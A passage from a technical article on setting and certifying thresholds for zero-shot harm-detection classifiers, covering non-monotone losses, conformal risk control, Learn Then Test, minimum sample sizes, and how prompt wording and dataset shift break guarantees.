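As τ decreases, the total harm falls until τ reaches 0.3 and then rises, because the last step adds more harm from false alarms than it removes from misses. Only τ = 0.3 meets a limit of 50. Flagging everything gives a total of 180, more than any threshold in the table, so it isn't a safe fallback for an operator.

Rates whose denominator changes with the threshold can also rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. At τ = 0.1, the false omission rate (the share of unflagged messages that are harmful) is 2 out of 602, or 0.33%. If lowering the threshold flags another 100 messages, all harmless, the rate rises to 2 out of 502, or 0.40%, although the filter misses the same two harmful messages. H stays the same because its denominator includes every positive, flagged or not.

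Precision usually rises with the threshold, but not always. If the highest-scoring message is harmless, precision at the strictest threshold is 0. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives the false discovery rate (1 minus precision) as a standard example of a non-monotonic loss. Its numerator and denominator both grow as the threshold falls, so the ratio can rise or fall.

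The same problem arises if the second stage can make mistakes. In the two-model system that Charalampakos and colleagues studied, passing more questions to a fallible expensive model would raise the error wherever the cheap model was more accurate. The thresholds that meet the limit can then form several separate intervals. The lowest feasible threshold still costs the least, but a search that assumes a single boundary may not find it.

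### How badly a guarantee can fail

Conformal risk control picks the least cautious threshold whose average loss on labelled cases, plus a small allowance for the next case, is within α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that the expected loss on a new case is then at most α if each case's loss is bounded and monotone and the most cautious threshold is safe.

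The proof starts with a hypothetical operator who also knows the new case's label and chooses a threshold that keeps the average loss over all the cases within α. The new case is statistically no different from the others, so its expected loss at that threshold is also at most α. The allowance makes the real threshold at least as cautious as the hypothetical one. Under monotonicity, a more cautious threshold can't increase the new case's loss, so its expected loss at the real threshold is also at most α.

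Without monotonicity, the last step fails, and the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the largest possible loss for any α (Proposition 2 of the same paper).

The proof of Proposition 2 uses N settings that each harm any given case with probability p, independently of the others, and one final setting that never does harm. On a small sample, one of the first N may look safe by chance, and this becomes more likely as N grows. The procedure then selects that setting, which still harms the next case with probability p. With enough settings and a p close to 1, the expected loss approaches its maximum.

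Suppose p is 0.5, α is 0.2, and there are 20 labelled cases. A setting passes if it harms at most 3 of the 20, which has a probability of about 1 in 800.

| Settings tried | Expected loss on a new case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 |

With 100 settings, the procedure usually finds none that passes by luck, so it falls back on the harmless setting. With 10,000, it almost always finds one, and the expected loss is two and a half times the limit. Real thresholds carry less of this risk than independent coin flips, because two neighbouring thresholds give the same decision in nearly every case.

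### A limit crossed three times

Another counterexample uses an ordinary threshold on a single score. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined a published rule for question answering. The system answers a question when its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold, and at most 20% of its answers may be wrong.

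In the counterexample, the model's uncertainty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model is wrong when its uncertainty is between 0.10 and 0.20 or above 0.60, and right otherwise. The same setup describes a filter if answered questions represent unflagged messages and wrong answers represent the harmful ones. The error rate among answers is then the false omission rate. The last column, calculated for comparison, is H with equal weights.

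| Threshold | Wrong answers as a share of answers given | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.125 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.625 | 20% | 25% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 100% |

The error rate crosses its limit at 0.125, 0.50 and 0.625, so the feasible thresholds form two separate ranges. A binary search that checked 0.30 would find an error rate of 33% and discard every threshold above 0.30, including the feasible range from 0.50 to 0.625. H, by contrast, never falls as the threshold rises.

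The published rule gives each correct answer a value of −0.2 and each wrong one +0.8, and adds these values in order of uncertainty. It selects the highest observed score at which the sum is −1 or lower, and answers nothing if no score qualifies. Wang and colleagues calculated its exact performance with 25 labelled cases by going through all 3,276 ways the cases can divide among the four bands. On average, 20.8% of the answers given are wrong, above the limit of 20%. The excess is small, but it occurred with accurate labels and with labelled and new cases drawn independently from the same distribution. According to the rule's original proof, these conditions guarantee control.

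### Repairs and their price

The simplest fix is to put the limit on a monotone quantity such as H. An operator who needs to limit total harm or the false omission rate has to use one of the methods below instead, each of which has a drawback.

#### Taking the running maximum

An operator can make a non-monotone loss monotone by replacing its value at each threshold with the highest value at that threshold or any more cautious one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control works again if the operator does this separately for each case's loss. If the operator averages the losses before taking the running maximum, they prove only that the error limit holds as the sample size approaches infinity.

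The order of the two steps matters a great deal. These are the totals from the worked example, with 0.1 as the most cautious threshold allowed:

| τ | Total harm | Running maximum of the total | Running maximum for each message, then added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 169 | 169 | 228 |
| 0.7 | 103.6 | 103.6 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 132 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 62 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

The last column counts all 300 false alarms that occur at 0.1 in the total for every threshold. With a limit of 80, the thresholds 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 meet the limit by their true totals, but only 0.1 meets it in the last column. With a limit of 50, no threshold meets the limit by either running maximum, although 0.3 has a true total of 45.

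*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) takes the running maximum of the average, so a threshold counts as feasible only if every more cautious one also passes. This is sometimes an advantage because it removes isolated thresholds that pass because of chance variation in the sample.

#### Measuring stability

Angelopoulos replaces monotonicity with stability, which measures how much the average loss changes when the procedure chooses its threshold with one case left out. For losses that aren't monotone, the operator estimates a stability term and subtracts it from α to set the target. Monotone losses don't need this correction.

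The correction can be tiny. It was 0.006 for a classifier of everyday images that declined to answer when unsure, with 1,000 labelled cases, and about 0.00007 for the false discovery rate in outlining intestinal polyps, with 500. But these are estimates from resampling the labelled data, and Angelopoulos leaves it to future work to prove that such estimates are reliable. The chosen threshold is most likely to be unstable when the risk comes close to α at two widely separated thresholds, as in the counterexample with three crossings, because adding or removing one case can then move the choice from one to the other.

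In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) search from the safest setting towards the least cautious and stop before the average loss first exceeds the limit, α. They prove that the expected loss is at most α + Kε. Here K is the fastest rate at which any case's loss can change with the setting, and ε is how far the chosen setting moves, on average, when one labelled case replaces another. A hard threshold makes the loss jump at each case's score, so no finite K exists and the bound doesn't apply unless the operator smooths the decision.

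The search can still work well in practice. Prinster and colleagues used it to filter false claims out of a language model's medical answers, and the share of kept claims that were false stayed within every limit they tried. The search also kept at least as many true claims as applying the running maximum to each loss did, and often many more.

#### Correcting for the number of thresholds

Trying more thresholds gives luck more chances, so an operator can also correct for their number. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, consider a fixed list of m thresholds and n labelled cases. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

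D = √(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m)))

| Labelled cases | D with 100 thresholds | D with 200 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0061 |

The excess depends much more on the sample size than on the number of thresholds, and doubling the latter hardly changes it. To secure a limit of 0.10 with 1,000 cases and 100 thresholds, the operator has to aim for about 0.044. That sample is too small to secure a limit of 0.05. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, when a threshold is selected this way from m candidates using n cases, the excess can be of order √(log m / n), so a better proof couldn't remove it in general.

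The methods were compared on a system that finds objects in photographs, using a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many. The limit was 0.33, and the test was repeated on 3,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Average number of objects reported | Splits with a test loss above 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, uncorrected | 5.1 | 48% |
| Running maximum of each loss | 12.6 | 2% |
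| Aiming for 0.33 − D | 8.7 | 1% |

Conformal risk control limits the average loss, which was close to 0.33, so the 48% is not in itself a failure. The running maximum made the system report more than twice as many objects. Lowering the limit instead added fewer, but the theorem also requires the true loss at the last threshold on the list to be within the lowered limit. That limit was about 0.29 by the formula, and the measured loss at the last threshold was about 0.32, so the theorem does not seem to cover this good result.

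#### Starting from a safe threshold

Wang and colleagues repair the question-answering rule by first certifying one safe threshold on separate data, then letting the search go only a limited number of cases beyond it. On a test of common-sense questions with a limit of 20% wrong answers, one model answered 67% of questions at the certified threshold and 78% after the extended search. The original rule answered nearly all of them with an error rate of 16%, so the repaired rule left many more questions unanswered even though the original was already within the limit on this data.

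*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) does not require monotonicity. For each threshold, the operator tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, and the threshold passes if the test rejects it. In one version, the operator starts with the threshold expected to be safest, runs each test with error probability δ, and stops at the first threshold that fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the thresholds that passed have risk at most α, and the operator can choose the one with the highest F1.

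*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a study of power-grid safety, gives a short proof. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof holds even if the risk rises and falls along the sequence, as long as the operator fixes the order without looking at the labelled cases used for the tests.

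Monotonicity still affects how much the tests can certify. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that a non-monotone risk curve can stop the sequence of tests early, leaving safe thresholds beyond that point uncertified. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) chose Learn Then Test because its risk was non-monotone across many models and datasets. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026), on speeding up text generation, found that some settings meant to be cautious were both slower and riskier than the reference. The paper relies mainly on Holm's correction, which doesn't require ordering the settings in advance but makes the tests stricter to account for the number of settings.

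The safest threshold can be the hardest to certify. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses alarms in intensive care. An earlier version tested thresholds in order, starting with the safest, and certified none for any of its 45 combinations of data split and risk limit. At the lowest threshold, the system may suppress no alarms, which leaves no data for a rate among suppressed alarms, so the upper bound on that rate is 100%. When the researchers tested all 59 thresholds and corrected for the number of tests, 17 runs had at least one acceptable threshold, but only one of those runs had the lowest threshold in its acceptable range.

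H doesn't have this problem, because its denominator includes all positives at every threshold. The filter misses nothing at the lowest threshold, so the sequence starts where the evidence of safety is strongest.

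## Checking the limit with a finite sample

At τ = 0.3, the filter in the worked example has an H of 0.096, within the limit of 0.10. That figure comes from a sample of 100 harmful messages, but the operator needs to know H for future messages. The filter missed 2 of the 20 severe messages, or 10%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its true miss rate for severe messages is 28%, because a filter with that rate would miss two or fewer out of 20 about 5% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the filter missed none of the 20, but the upper bound is still 13.9%. Severe messages carry 200 of the 280 units of weight, so most of the uncertainty in H comes from these 20 cases.

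### Why a passing threshold often fails later

For a threshold fixed in advance, chance makes the observed H too high about as often as too low. A search favors thresholds whose observed H is too low, because the operator keeps only those with an observed H of at most α. A threshold with a true H slightly above α passes if the sample happens to contain few hard cases. When the limit binds, the F1 search also tends to choose the highest threshold that passed, where the true H is closest to the limit and most likely to exceed it.

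Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and found that the error rate at such thresholds exceeded the limit about half the time. The scores of the two classes followed overlapping bell curves, and the limit on the more serious error was 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error rate over five parts of the data, did no better. The scores needed no training, so this average is almost the same as the error rate in the whole sample.

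More data makes the excess smaller but hardly less frequent. The table below assumes a 10% limit on plain misses and an operator who picks the highest threshold that meets that limit on the sample. The last column gives the number of misses allowed by the order-statistic rule, a correction explained below.

| Positives in the sample | Misses allowed by the observed rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% | Misses allowed by the order-statistic rule |
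|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 65% | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 58% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 53% | 84 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 51% | 950 |

The true miss rate typically differs from the observed one by about three percentage points with 100 positives, but by only about 0.3 points with 10,000, which few operators would mind.

Three corrections deal with the problem. Each uses a calibration sample, a set of labelled cases set aside for choosing or certifying the threshold. Despite the sample's name, none of the corrections needs calibrated scores.

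### The order-statistic rule

An order statistic is the value at a given rank in a sorted sample, such as the third-lowest score. Tong and colleagues use one as the threshold. For a limit on misses, the steps are:

1. Choose the limit α on the miss rate, and δ, the acceptable probability that the true miss rate exceeds it.
2. Score the n positives in the calibration sample and sort them from lowest to highest.
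3. For m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, calculate the probability of m or fewer misses among n positives if the true miss rate is α.
4. Find the largest m for which this probability is at most δ, and set the threshold at the score ranked m + 1.

The filter then misses the m positives with lower scores. The probability in step 3 is a binomial sum:

v(m) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j), for j from 0 to m

The threshold is too high only if the sample contains too few low-scoring positives. If α is 10%, the true miss rate exceeds 10% only if at most m of the n sampled positives fall among the lowest-scoring 10% of all future positives. Each sampled positive has a 10% chance of falling in that group, independently of the others, so the probability of this is v(m). This holds for any distribution of scores. If no two scores are equal, v(m) is the exact probability of exceeding the limit, and otherwise it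 is an upper bound. Many zero-shot classifiers give coarse scores that produce ties, so the rule can be stricter than it needs to be.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold is at most α. The miss rate cannot fall as the threshold rises, so every lower threshold then meets the limit too, and the operator can use the same data to pick the one with the best F1.

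For 100 positives, an α of 0.10 and a δ of 0.05, the rule allows 4 misses. In the worked example, the classifier misses 9 positives at τ = 0.3, which is too many, but only 2 at τ = 0.1, which passes. This count doesn't weight misses by harm. To limit H, an operator can apply the rule to severe and mild messages separately and use the lower of the two thresholds. H is a weighted average of the two tiers' miss rates, so it can't exceed α if neither rate does. The operator has to divide δ between the tiers. With 0.025 for each, the severe tier needs at least 36 messages, but the example has only 20.

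Tong and colleagues' full algorithm uses half of the more important class to train the model that produces the scores. A zero-shot classifier needs no training, so all the labelled positives can be used to choose the threshold. This matters most when positives are rare. In one of their datasets, only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a state-led mass killing, which left 30 for choosing the threshold. They suggest 20% as a reasonable limit on the share of killings missed, at 90% confidence, for analysts who accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other cases.

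### The smallest sample that can support a limit

The best possible result is a sample with no misses at all. If the true miss rate were α, the filter would still catch all n positives with probability (1 − α)^n. A clean sample is therefore convincing only if

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

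For a limit of 1% and a δ of 5%, n must be at least 299. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the floor is roughly 3/α whenever δ is 5% and α is small. Every miss in the sample raises the requirement:

| Limit on the miss rate | Positives needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Tong and colleagues give the same formula but swap two results in their printed examples. The minimum sample size is 29 for a limit of 10% with a δ of 5%, and 45 for a limit of 5% with a δ of 10%.

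These are numbers of positives, so if one message in 1,000 is harmful, an operator who labels messages at random has to read about 299,000 to find 299 positives. Collecting harmful messages from user complaints takes much less work, but people may complain mostly about the obvious ones, which the filter probably catches. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so 50 copies of one threat count as little more than a single case.

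A severity limit is especially hard to check because severe cases are usually the rarest. Even if the filter classifies all 20 severe messages in the example correctly, they can't support a limit below 13.9% at 95% confidence.

### Conformal risk control

The second correction deals with severity weights directly. Conformal risk control adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the calibration sample and requires the average to stay within the limit. If R(τ) is the average loss over n cases and B is the largest loss any case can have, the rule picks the highest threshold at which

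(n × R(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

To apply it to H, we first divide the weights by 10, so that a missed severe message has a loss of 1 and a missed mild one has a loss of 0.1. The 100 positives then have a total weight of 28, or 0.28 each on average. A limit of 0.10 on H becomes a limit of 0.10 × 0.28 = 0.028 on the average loss per positive.

At τ = 0.3, the filter misses two severe messages and seven mild ones, for a total loss of 2.7. The rule gives (2.7 + 1)/101 = 0.037, which fails because it is above the limit of 0.028. At τ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.2 and the rule gives (0.2 + 1)/101 = 0.012, which passes. On the original scale, the correction lowers the missed weight the operator can allow from 28 to 18. If the error rates stayed the same, the sample would need about 972 positives to keep τ = 0.3, because its average loss of 0.027 is so close to the limit.

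This calculation treats the average weight of 0.28 as known, although it comes from the same sample. An operator can avoid this assumption by defining each positive's loss as 0.9 times its weight if the filter misses it and −0.1 times its weight if the filter catches it. The expected loss is then zero or less exactly when H is at most 0.10. The largest possible loss is 0.9, so the rule requires the total loss plus 0.9 to be at most zero. That sum is 0.8 at τ = 0.3, which still fails, and −1.7 at τ = 0.1, which still passes.

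The guarantee covers the average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, not the particular sample in hand. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on outlining polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 labelled images and a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although part of the spread comes from measuring the miss rate on only 781 images.

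Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss at or below the limit and, under mild conditions, no more than 2B/(n + 1) below it, so the threshold is only slightly stricter than necessary. This guarantee is an average over possible samples. A platform that sets hundreds of thresholds can rely on the average because lucky and unlucky samples offset each other, but a hospital that sets one threshold from an unlucky sample could exceed the limit for as long as it keeps that threshold.

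The average guarantee needs fewer positives than the order-statistic rule. With no misses, it requires B/(n + 1) to be within the limit, so 99 positives are enough for a 1% limit on plain misses, instead of 299.

### Learn Then Test

The third correction combines severity weights with a guarantee about the sample in hand. In *Learn then Test*, which appeared in the Annals of Applied Statistics in 2025, Angelopoulos and colleagues treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

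1. List the candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration sample.
2. For each one, assume that its true risk exceeds α, and calculate a p-value, which bounds the probability of observing a risk this low if the assumption is true.
3. Keep the thresholds with small enough p-values, using a procedure that limits the chance of keeping even one bad threshold to δ.
4. Choose the threshold with the best F1 from those that remain, if convenient on the same data.

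Step 3 has several versions. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so with 100 candidates and a δ of 0.05, each p-value must be at most 0.0005. This is stricter than necessary for thresholds, because neighbouring ones make nearly the same errors. The operator can instead test thresholds in a fixed order, which uses the full δ at every step. For H, this means starting at the lowest threshold and moving up until one fails. If there are several limits, such as one on severe misses and another on false alarms, the operator uses each threshold's largest p-value.

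For plain misses, the p-value is the binomial sum v(m) from the order-statistic rule, so both methods again allow 4 misses among 100 positives. Weighted losses need another formula. For losses between 0 and 1 and an average loss R no higher than the limit α, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the smaller of two bounds:

exp(−n × h) and e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR⌉)

where h = R ln(R/α) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − α)). The second bound is a binomial probability multiplied by e, about 2.72, with the total loss nR rounded up to a whole number.

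At τ = 0.1 in the example, R is 0.002 and the limit is 0.028, so h is about 0.021 and the first bound is about 0.12. The second bound is 0.62, so the p-value is 0.12. The table compares all three corrections at this limit, with the order-statistic rule applied to plain misses.

| τ | H | Order-statistic rule: v(m), at most 0.05 | Conformal quantity, at most 0.028 | Learn Then Test: p-value, at most 0.05 |
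|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.096 | 0.45 | 0.037 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | Below 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.058 |

Learn Then Test certifies no threshold on this sample. Even the threshold that flags everything fails, although it can't miss a message. The test relies only on the sample, which has 100 positives, and it needs 106. The operator can skip the test for that threshold because flagging everything is safe by definition, but τ = 0.1 still fails. For τ = 0.1, the sample supports a limit on H of about 0.13 with 95% confidence. At the same error rates, certifying τ = 0.1 under the original limit would take about 143 positives, and certifying τ = 0.3 with this test would take more than 100,000.

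The operator therefore has a choice between τ = 0.1, which satisfies the average guarantee, and no certified threshold. An observed H of 0.007 is far below 0.10, and most operators would probably accept it. But only 20 cases provide evidence against a high miss rate on severe messages.

The method is sometimes less strict than this. In a test on images with two limits and a δ of 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that one version exceeded a limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits, the most that δ allows.

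### A test on 47 pairs of models and datasets

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, published by Soundouss Messoudi and Youness Mansar in October 2026, provides the most direct evidence on zero-shot scores. System One models take a question written in words and return a probability instead of text. Messoudi and Mansar tested several of them, including Jev and GPT-6-Luna, alongside specialist models and two models they trained on the tasks. Of the six datasets, two contain harmful prompts, one contains prompt injections, one contains records of unsafe behaviour by AI agents, and two concern discarding irrelevant documents. In those last two, a miss is a relevant document thrown away.

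Each model gave scores on each dataset, making 47 pairs in all. Messoudi and Mansar limited the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged cases that are positive, to six different values from 5% to 50%. That makes 282 settings. In each one they compared three ways of choosing a threshold:

- Setting τ equal to the limit. With calibrated scores this would be safe, because cases scored below 0.15 would contain less than 15% positives.
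- Taking the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that met the limit on the calibration sample.
- Applying Learn Then Test in a fixed order, with a δ of 10%.

The false omission rate was then measured on separate test data. The table gives the number of settings in which this rate exceeded the limit, out of those in which the method returned a threshold and the rate was defined.

| Limit | τ equal to the limit | Tuned on the sample | Learn Then Test |
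|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 of 34 | 19 of 23 | 0 of 10 |
| 10% | 22 of 38 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 20 |
| 15% | 23 of 41 | 20 of 32 | 1 of 24 |
| 20% | 20 of 43 | 19 of 34 | 3 of 29 |
| 40% | 13 of 47 | 20 of 44 | 4 of 34 |
| 50% | 4 of 47 | 12 of 46 | 3 of 36 |
| All | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 108 of 209 (51.7%) | 12 of 153 (7.8%) |
| Average excess, in percentage points | 7.09 | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| Largest excess, in percentage points | 73.3 | 8.6 | 3.5 |

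Tuning on the sample exceeded the limit most often, but usually only slightly. Trusting the scores led to the worst failures. With that method and a limit of 15%, the model Span-01 let through 95% of the harmless prompts in one moderation dataset, but 61% of everything it let through was harmful. Trusting the scores could also be needlessly strict. On the other moderation dataset, Jev let through 69% of the harmless prompts with τ at 0.15. The threshold from Learn Then Test let through 97% and was still within the limit.

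The overall figures understate how often the methods fail at stricter limits, because they include the two loosest ones. About half the cases in most of these datasets are positive, so a filter that flagged nothing would come close to meeting a limit of 50%. At limits of 20% or less, the rule of setting τ equal to the limit failed in 56% of settings, tuning in 64% and Learn Then Test in 6%.

These totals also favor Learn Then Test, because it returned a threshold in only 153 settings, and those were probably the easier ones. A fairer comparison uses the same settings for both methods. At a limit of 15%, Learn Then Test certified thresholds for 24 pairs, and one of those thresholds exceeded the limit. In the published results, thresholds tuned on the sample exceeded it for 16 of the same 24 pairs. The certified thresholds were less useful, letting through 73% of harmless or irrelevant cases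 on average, compared with 80% for the tuned ones.

The larger loss came from the settings where Learn Then Test returned no threshold, which were 129 of the 282, including 37 of the 47 at a limit of 5%. If the filter flags everything in those settings, the average share of harmless or irrelevant cases it lets through at a limit of 15% falls to 37% over all 47 pairs. The average for tuning is 50% if the filter also flags everything in the 15 pairs where no threshold met the limit on the sample.

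The 7.8% is only an indirect measure of δ, because each dataset had a single random split and the test sets of 250 to 1,050 cases are small enough for a sound threshold to exceed the limit by chance. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, come closer to measuring δ. They studied a promised accuracy for decisions that a model makes without human review, and in each of 190 evaluations they repeated the choice of threshold on thousands of draws of labelled data. The promise failed in 147 evaluations when the threshold was chosen by observed accuracy, and in none when it was chosen by Learn Then Test. When they called the models again on new items, however, the promise failed in two of six cases even with Learn Then Test, which shows that the guarantee depends on new data resembling the sample.

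Neither study limits H. The sample floor for the false omission rate is a minimum number of unflagged cases, which are plentiful, but for H it is a minimum number of positives. A limit on H may therefore be harder to certify where harm is rare, even though H is monotone and the false omission rate isn't.

### Software

MAPIE, an open-source Python library, implements these methods. For classifiers that assign several labels to each case, its *Risk Control* documentation lists conformal risk control as the default for recall and Learn Then Test as the method for precision, which isn't monotone.

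An operator can also define a new error measure by specifying which cases count and which of those are errors or successes, as in MAPIE's *Defining a custom risk for binary classification*. The example there requires a specificity of at least 0.80 with 90% confidence, then picks the certified threshold with the highest recall. An operator could instead require a minimum recall and pick the certified threshold with the highest F1. Severity weights don't fit directly, because whether a case counts and whether it is an error are both yes-or-no conditions. But an operator can limit severe misses alone by leaving mild positives out of the calibration sample.

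A second example, MAPIE's *Control multiple risks of a binary classifier*, sets limits on the precision and recall of a small neural network, using 500 calibration cases and a 90% confidence level. When precision must be at least 0.75 and recall at least 0.70, the library finds 24 thresholds that satisfy both limits. When the minimums are 0.85 and 0.80, it finds thresholds that satisfy each limit separately but none that satisfy both. It then issues a warning that suggests a larger calibration set, a better model or looser targets.

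### When no threshold passes

An operator should decide in advance what the system will do if no threshold passes, because an operator about to launch a filter will be under pressure to use the best-looking uncertified threshold. When no threshold passes, conformal risk control falls back to the most cautious setting, at which the filter blocks every input or keeps every document. Messoudi and Mansar use the same idea for systems in which no human can take over.

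That choice protects against misses, but how sensible it is depends on what a flag does. Keeping every document only makes a language model's input longer. Blocking every message shuts down the service, and sending every message to moderators may overwhelm them. A company replacing an older filter could keep the old one running instead. That adds no new harm, but the old filter may also exceed the limit, and the company won't know unless it tests that filter on the same sample.

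Labelling more positives helps when the observed H is well below the limit, as at τ = 0.1 in the example, but it helps little when the classifier separates the classes badly. Messoudi and Mansar certified a threshold for Kev, a small zero-shot model, in 13 of 36 settings. After training it for a further 37 minutes on about 10,000 labelled examples, they certified one in 31 of 36, using calibration samples of the same size. The trained classifier is no longer zero-shot, however, and training it takes far more labels than choosing a threshold alone.

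Relaxing the limit until a threshold passes defeats the limit's purpose, and so does repeating the test on fresh samples without a correction. Each attempt has a chance of up to δ of certifying a bad threshold, so two attempts with δ = 5% can certify one nearly 10% of the time. An operator who expects to try twice can keep the total chance at or below 5% by using δ = 2.5% for each attempt.

A certificate also deserves less trust when the classifier is poor. Learn Then Test limits the probability of certifying a bad threshold to δ, but it doesn't limit the share of certified thresholds that are bad. Suppose δ is 5% and every candidate threshold for a classifier breaks the limit on harm-weighted errors. The procedure will usually return nothing, but on up to 5% of samples it will wrongly certify a threshold. An operator who tests 100 such classifiers could therefore certify up to five unsafe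 thresholds on average, and no safe ones.

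## Whether the limit still holds under new prompts, data and classes

The finite-sample guarantees for a certified threshold assume that future cases resemble the calibration sample and that the classifier scores them the same way. A conventional classifier, trained for one task and then left unchanged, often comes close to meeting both conditions. An operator of a zero-shot classifier can easily violate either one, because rewriting the sentence that defines the category changes how the model scores cases, and applying the model to a new task changes the cases themselves.

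### Rewording the prompt

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* measures how much a prompt's wording affects a model's scores. Seven models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, all of which take images and text, classified content as safe or unsafe. Each had to begin its answer with U for unsafe or S for safe, and the score was the probability of U relative to S. The researchers wrote 15 prompts for the same task that differed in phrasing and in whether the model could add an explanation after the letter. The benchmarks were UnsafeBench, a set of images, and HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs each image with a user's question.

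The score of a single input varied across the 15 prompts with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. For comparison, an input that scores 0.3 under half the prompts and 0.7 under the other half has a standard deviation of 0.2. Differences between prompts with the same type of output instruction accounted for 87% of the variance, so standardising the answer format would not remove it. The models made more errors on the inputs whose scores varied most. For Qwen3-VL 8B on HoliSafe-Bench, the error rate was 15% in the tenth of inputs whose scores varied least and 53% in the tenth whose scores varied most.

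Rewording the prompt changes the order of the scores as well as their overall level, so the operator can't correct for it just by moving the threshold. Gemma 3 12B ranked an unsafe image above a safe one 80% of the time with its best prompt but 35% of the time with its worst, which is worse than guessing.

An automatic search picked that worst prompt because it had the lowest log loss, a measure that penalises confident errors heavily. On the training images, the prompt was wrong 52% of the time, against 29% for a typical prompt, but fewer of its errors were confident. An operator who intends to apply a threshold should therefore compare prompts by their errors at a threshold. The study also cites *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), in which paraphrasing a moderation policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points.

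### Moving a threshold to another dataset

The same study tested whether a limit survives a change of data. On 8,109 training images from UnsafeBench, the researchers set each threshold to catch as many unsafe images as possible with at most 5% false alarms. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to UnsafeBench's test images and to HoliSafe-Bench. These are averages over the seven models:

| Score | False alarms, UnsafeBench test | False alarms, HoliSafe-Bench |
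|---|---|---|
| One prompt, chosen for the 5% target | 5.9% | 16.2% |
| One prompt, calibrated | 5.1% | 19.5% |
| Average of 15 prompts | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| Average of 15 prompts, calibrated | 6.0% | 17.4% |

The limit nearly held on new images from the same benchmark, but on the other benchmark false alarms were more than three times the target. Calibrating the averaged score changed none of the 127,428 decisions compared, because the calibration curve was strictly increasing and the threshold moved along with the scores.

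HoliSafe-Bench labels the image and the question together, and its prompts mention both, so the task changed along with the images. Gradual drift in one platform's traffic might do less damage. But people choose zero-shot classifiers so that they can reuse one model for a related task.

This limit was on false alarms. Average misses fell on HoliSafe-Bench, from 72% to 55% for the calibrated single prompt, because the models flagged more of everything. An operator with a limit on misses could not count on that, as individual models and prompts show:

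| Model | False alarms, UnsafeBench → HoliSafe-Bench | Misses, UnsafeBench → HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 5.2% → 18.7% | 68% → 46% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5, explanation allowed | 4.2% → 23.1% | 77% → 47% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5, label only | 5.4% → 1.4% | 74% → 92% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 4.8% → 0.6% | 77% → 95% |

A limit on misses fails when harmful cases score lower on the new data than on the old. That happened with Llama and with MiniCPM under one prompt, but under another prompt MiniCPM scored harmful cases higher on the new data. The results on UnsafeBench didn't predict either change. All these thresholds miss far too much to meet a limit on H of, say, 10%. Meeting it would require much lower thresholds, and the study doesn't report how those transfer. It does show that the wording of the prompt can affect whether scores rise or fall on new data.

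### One threshold for many categories

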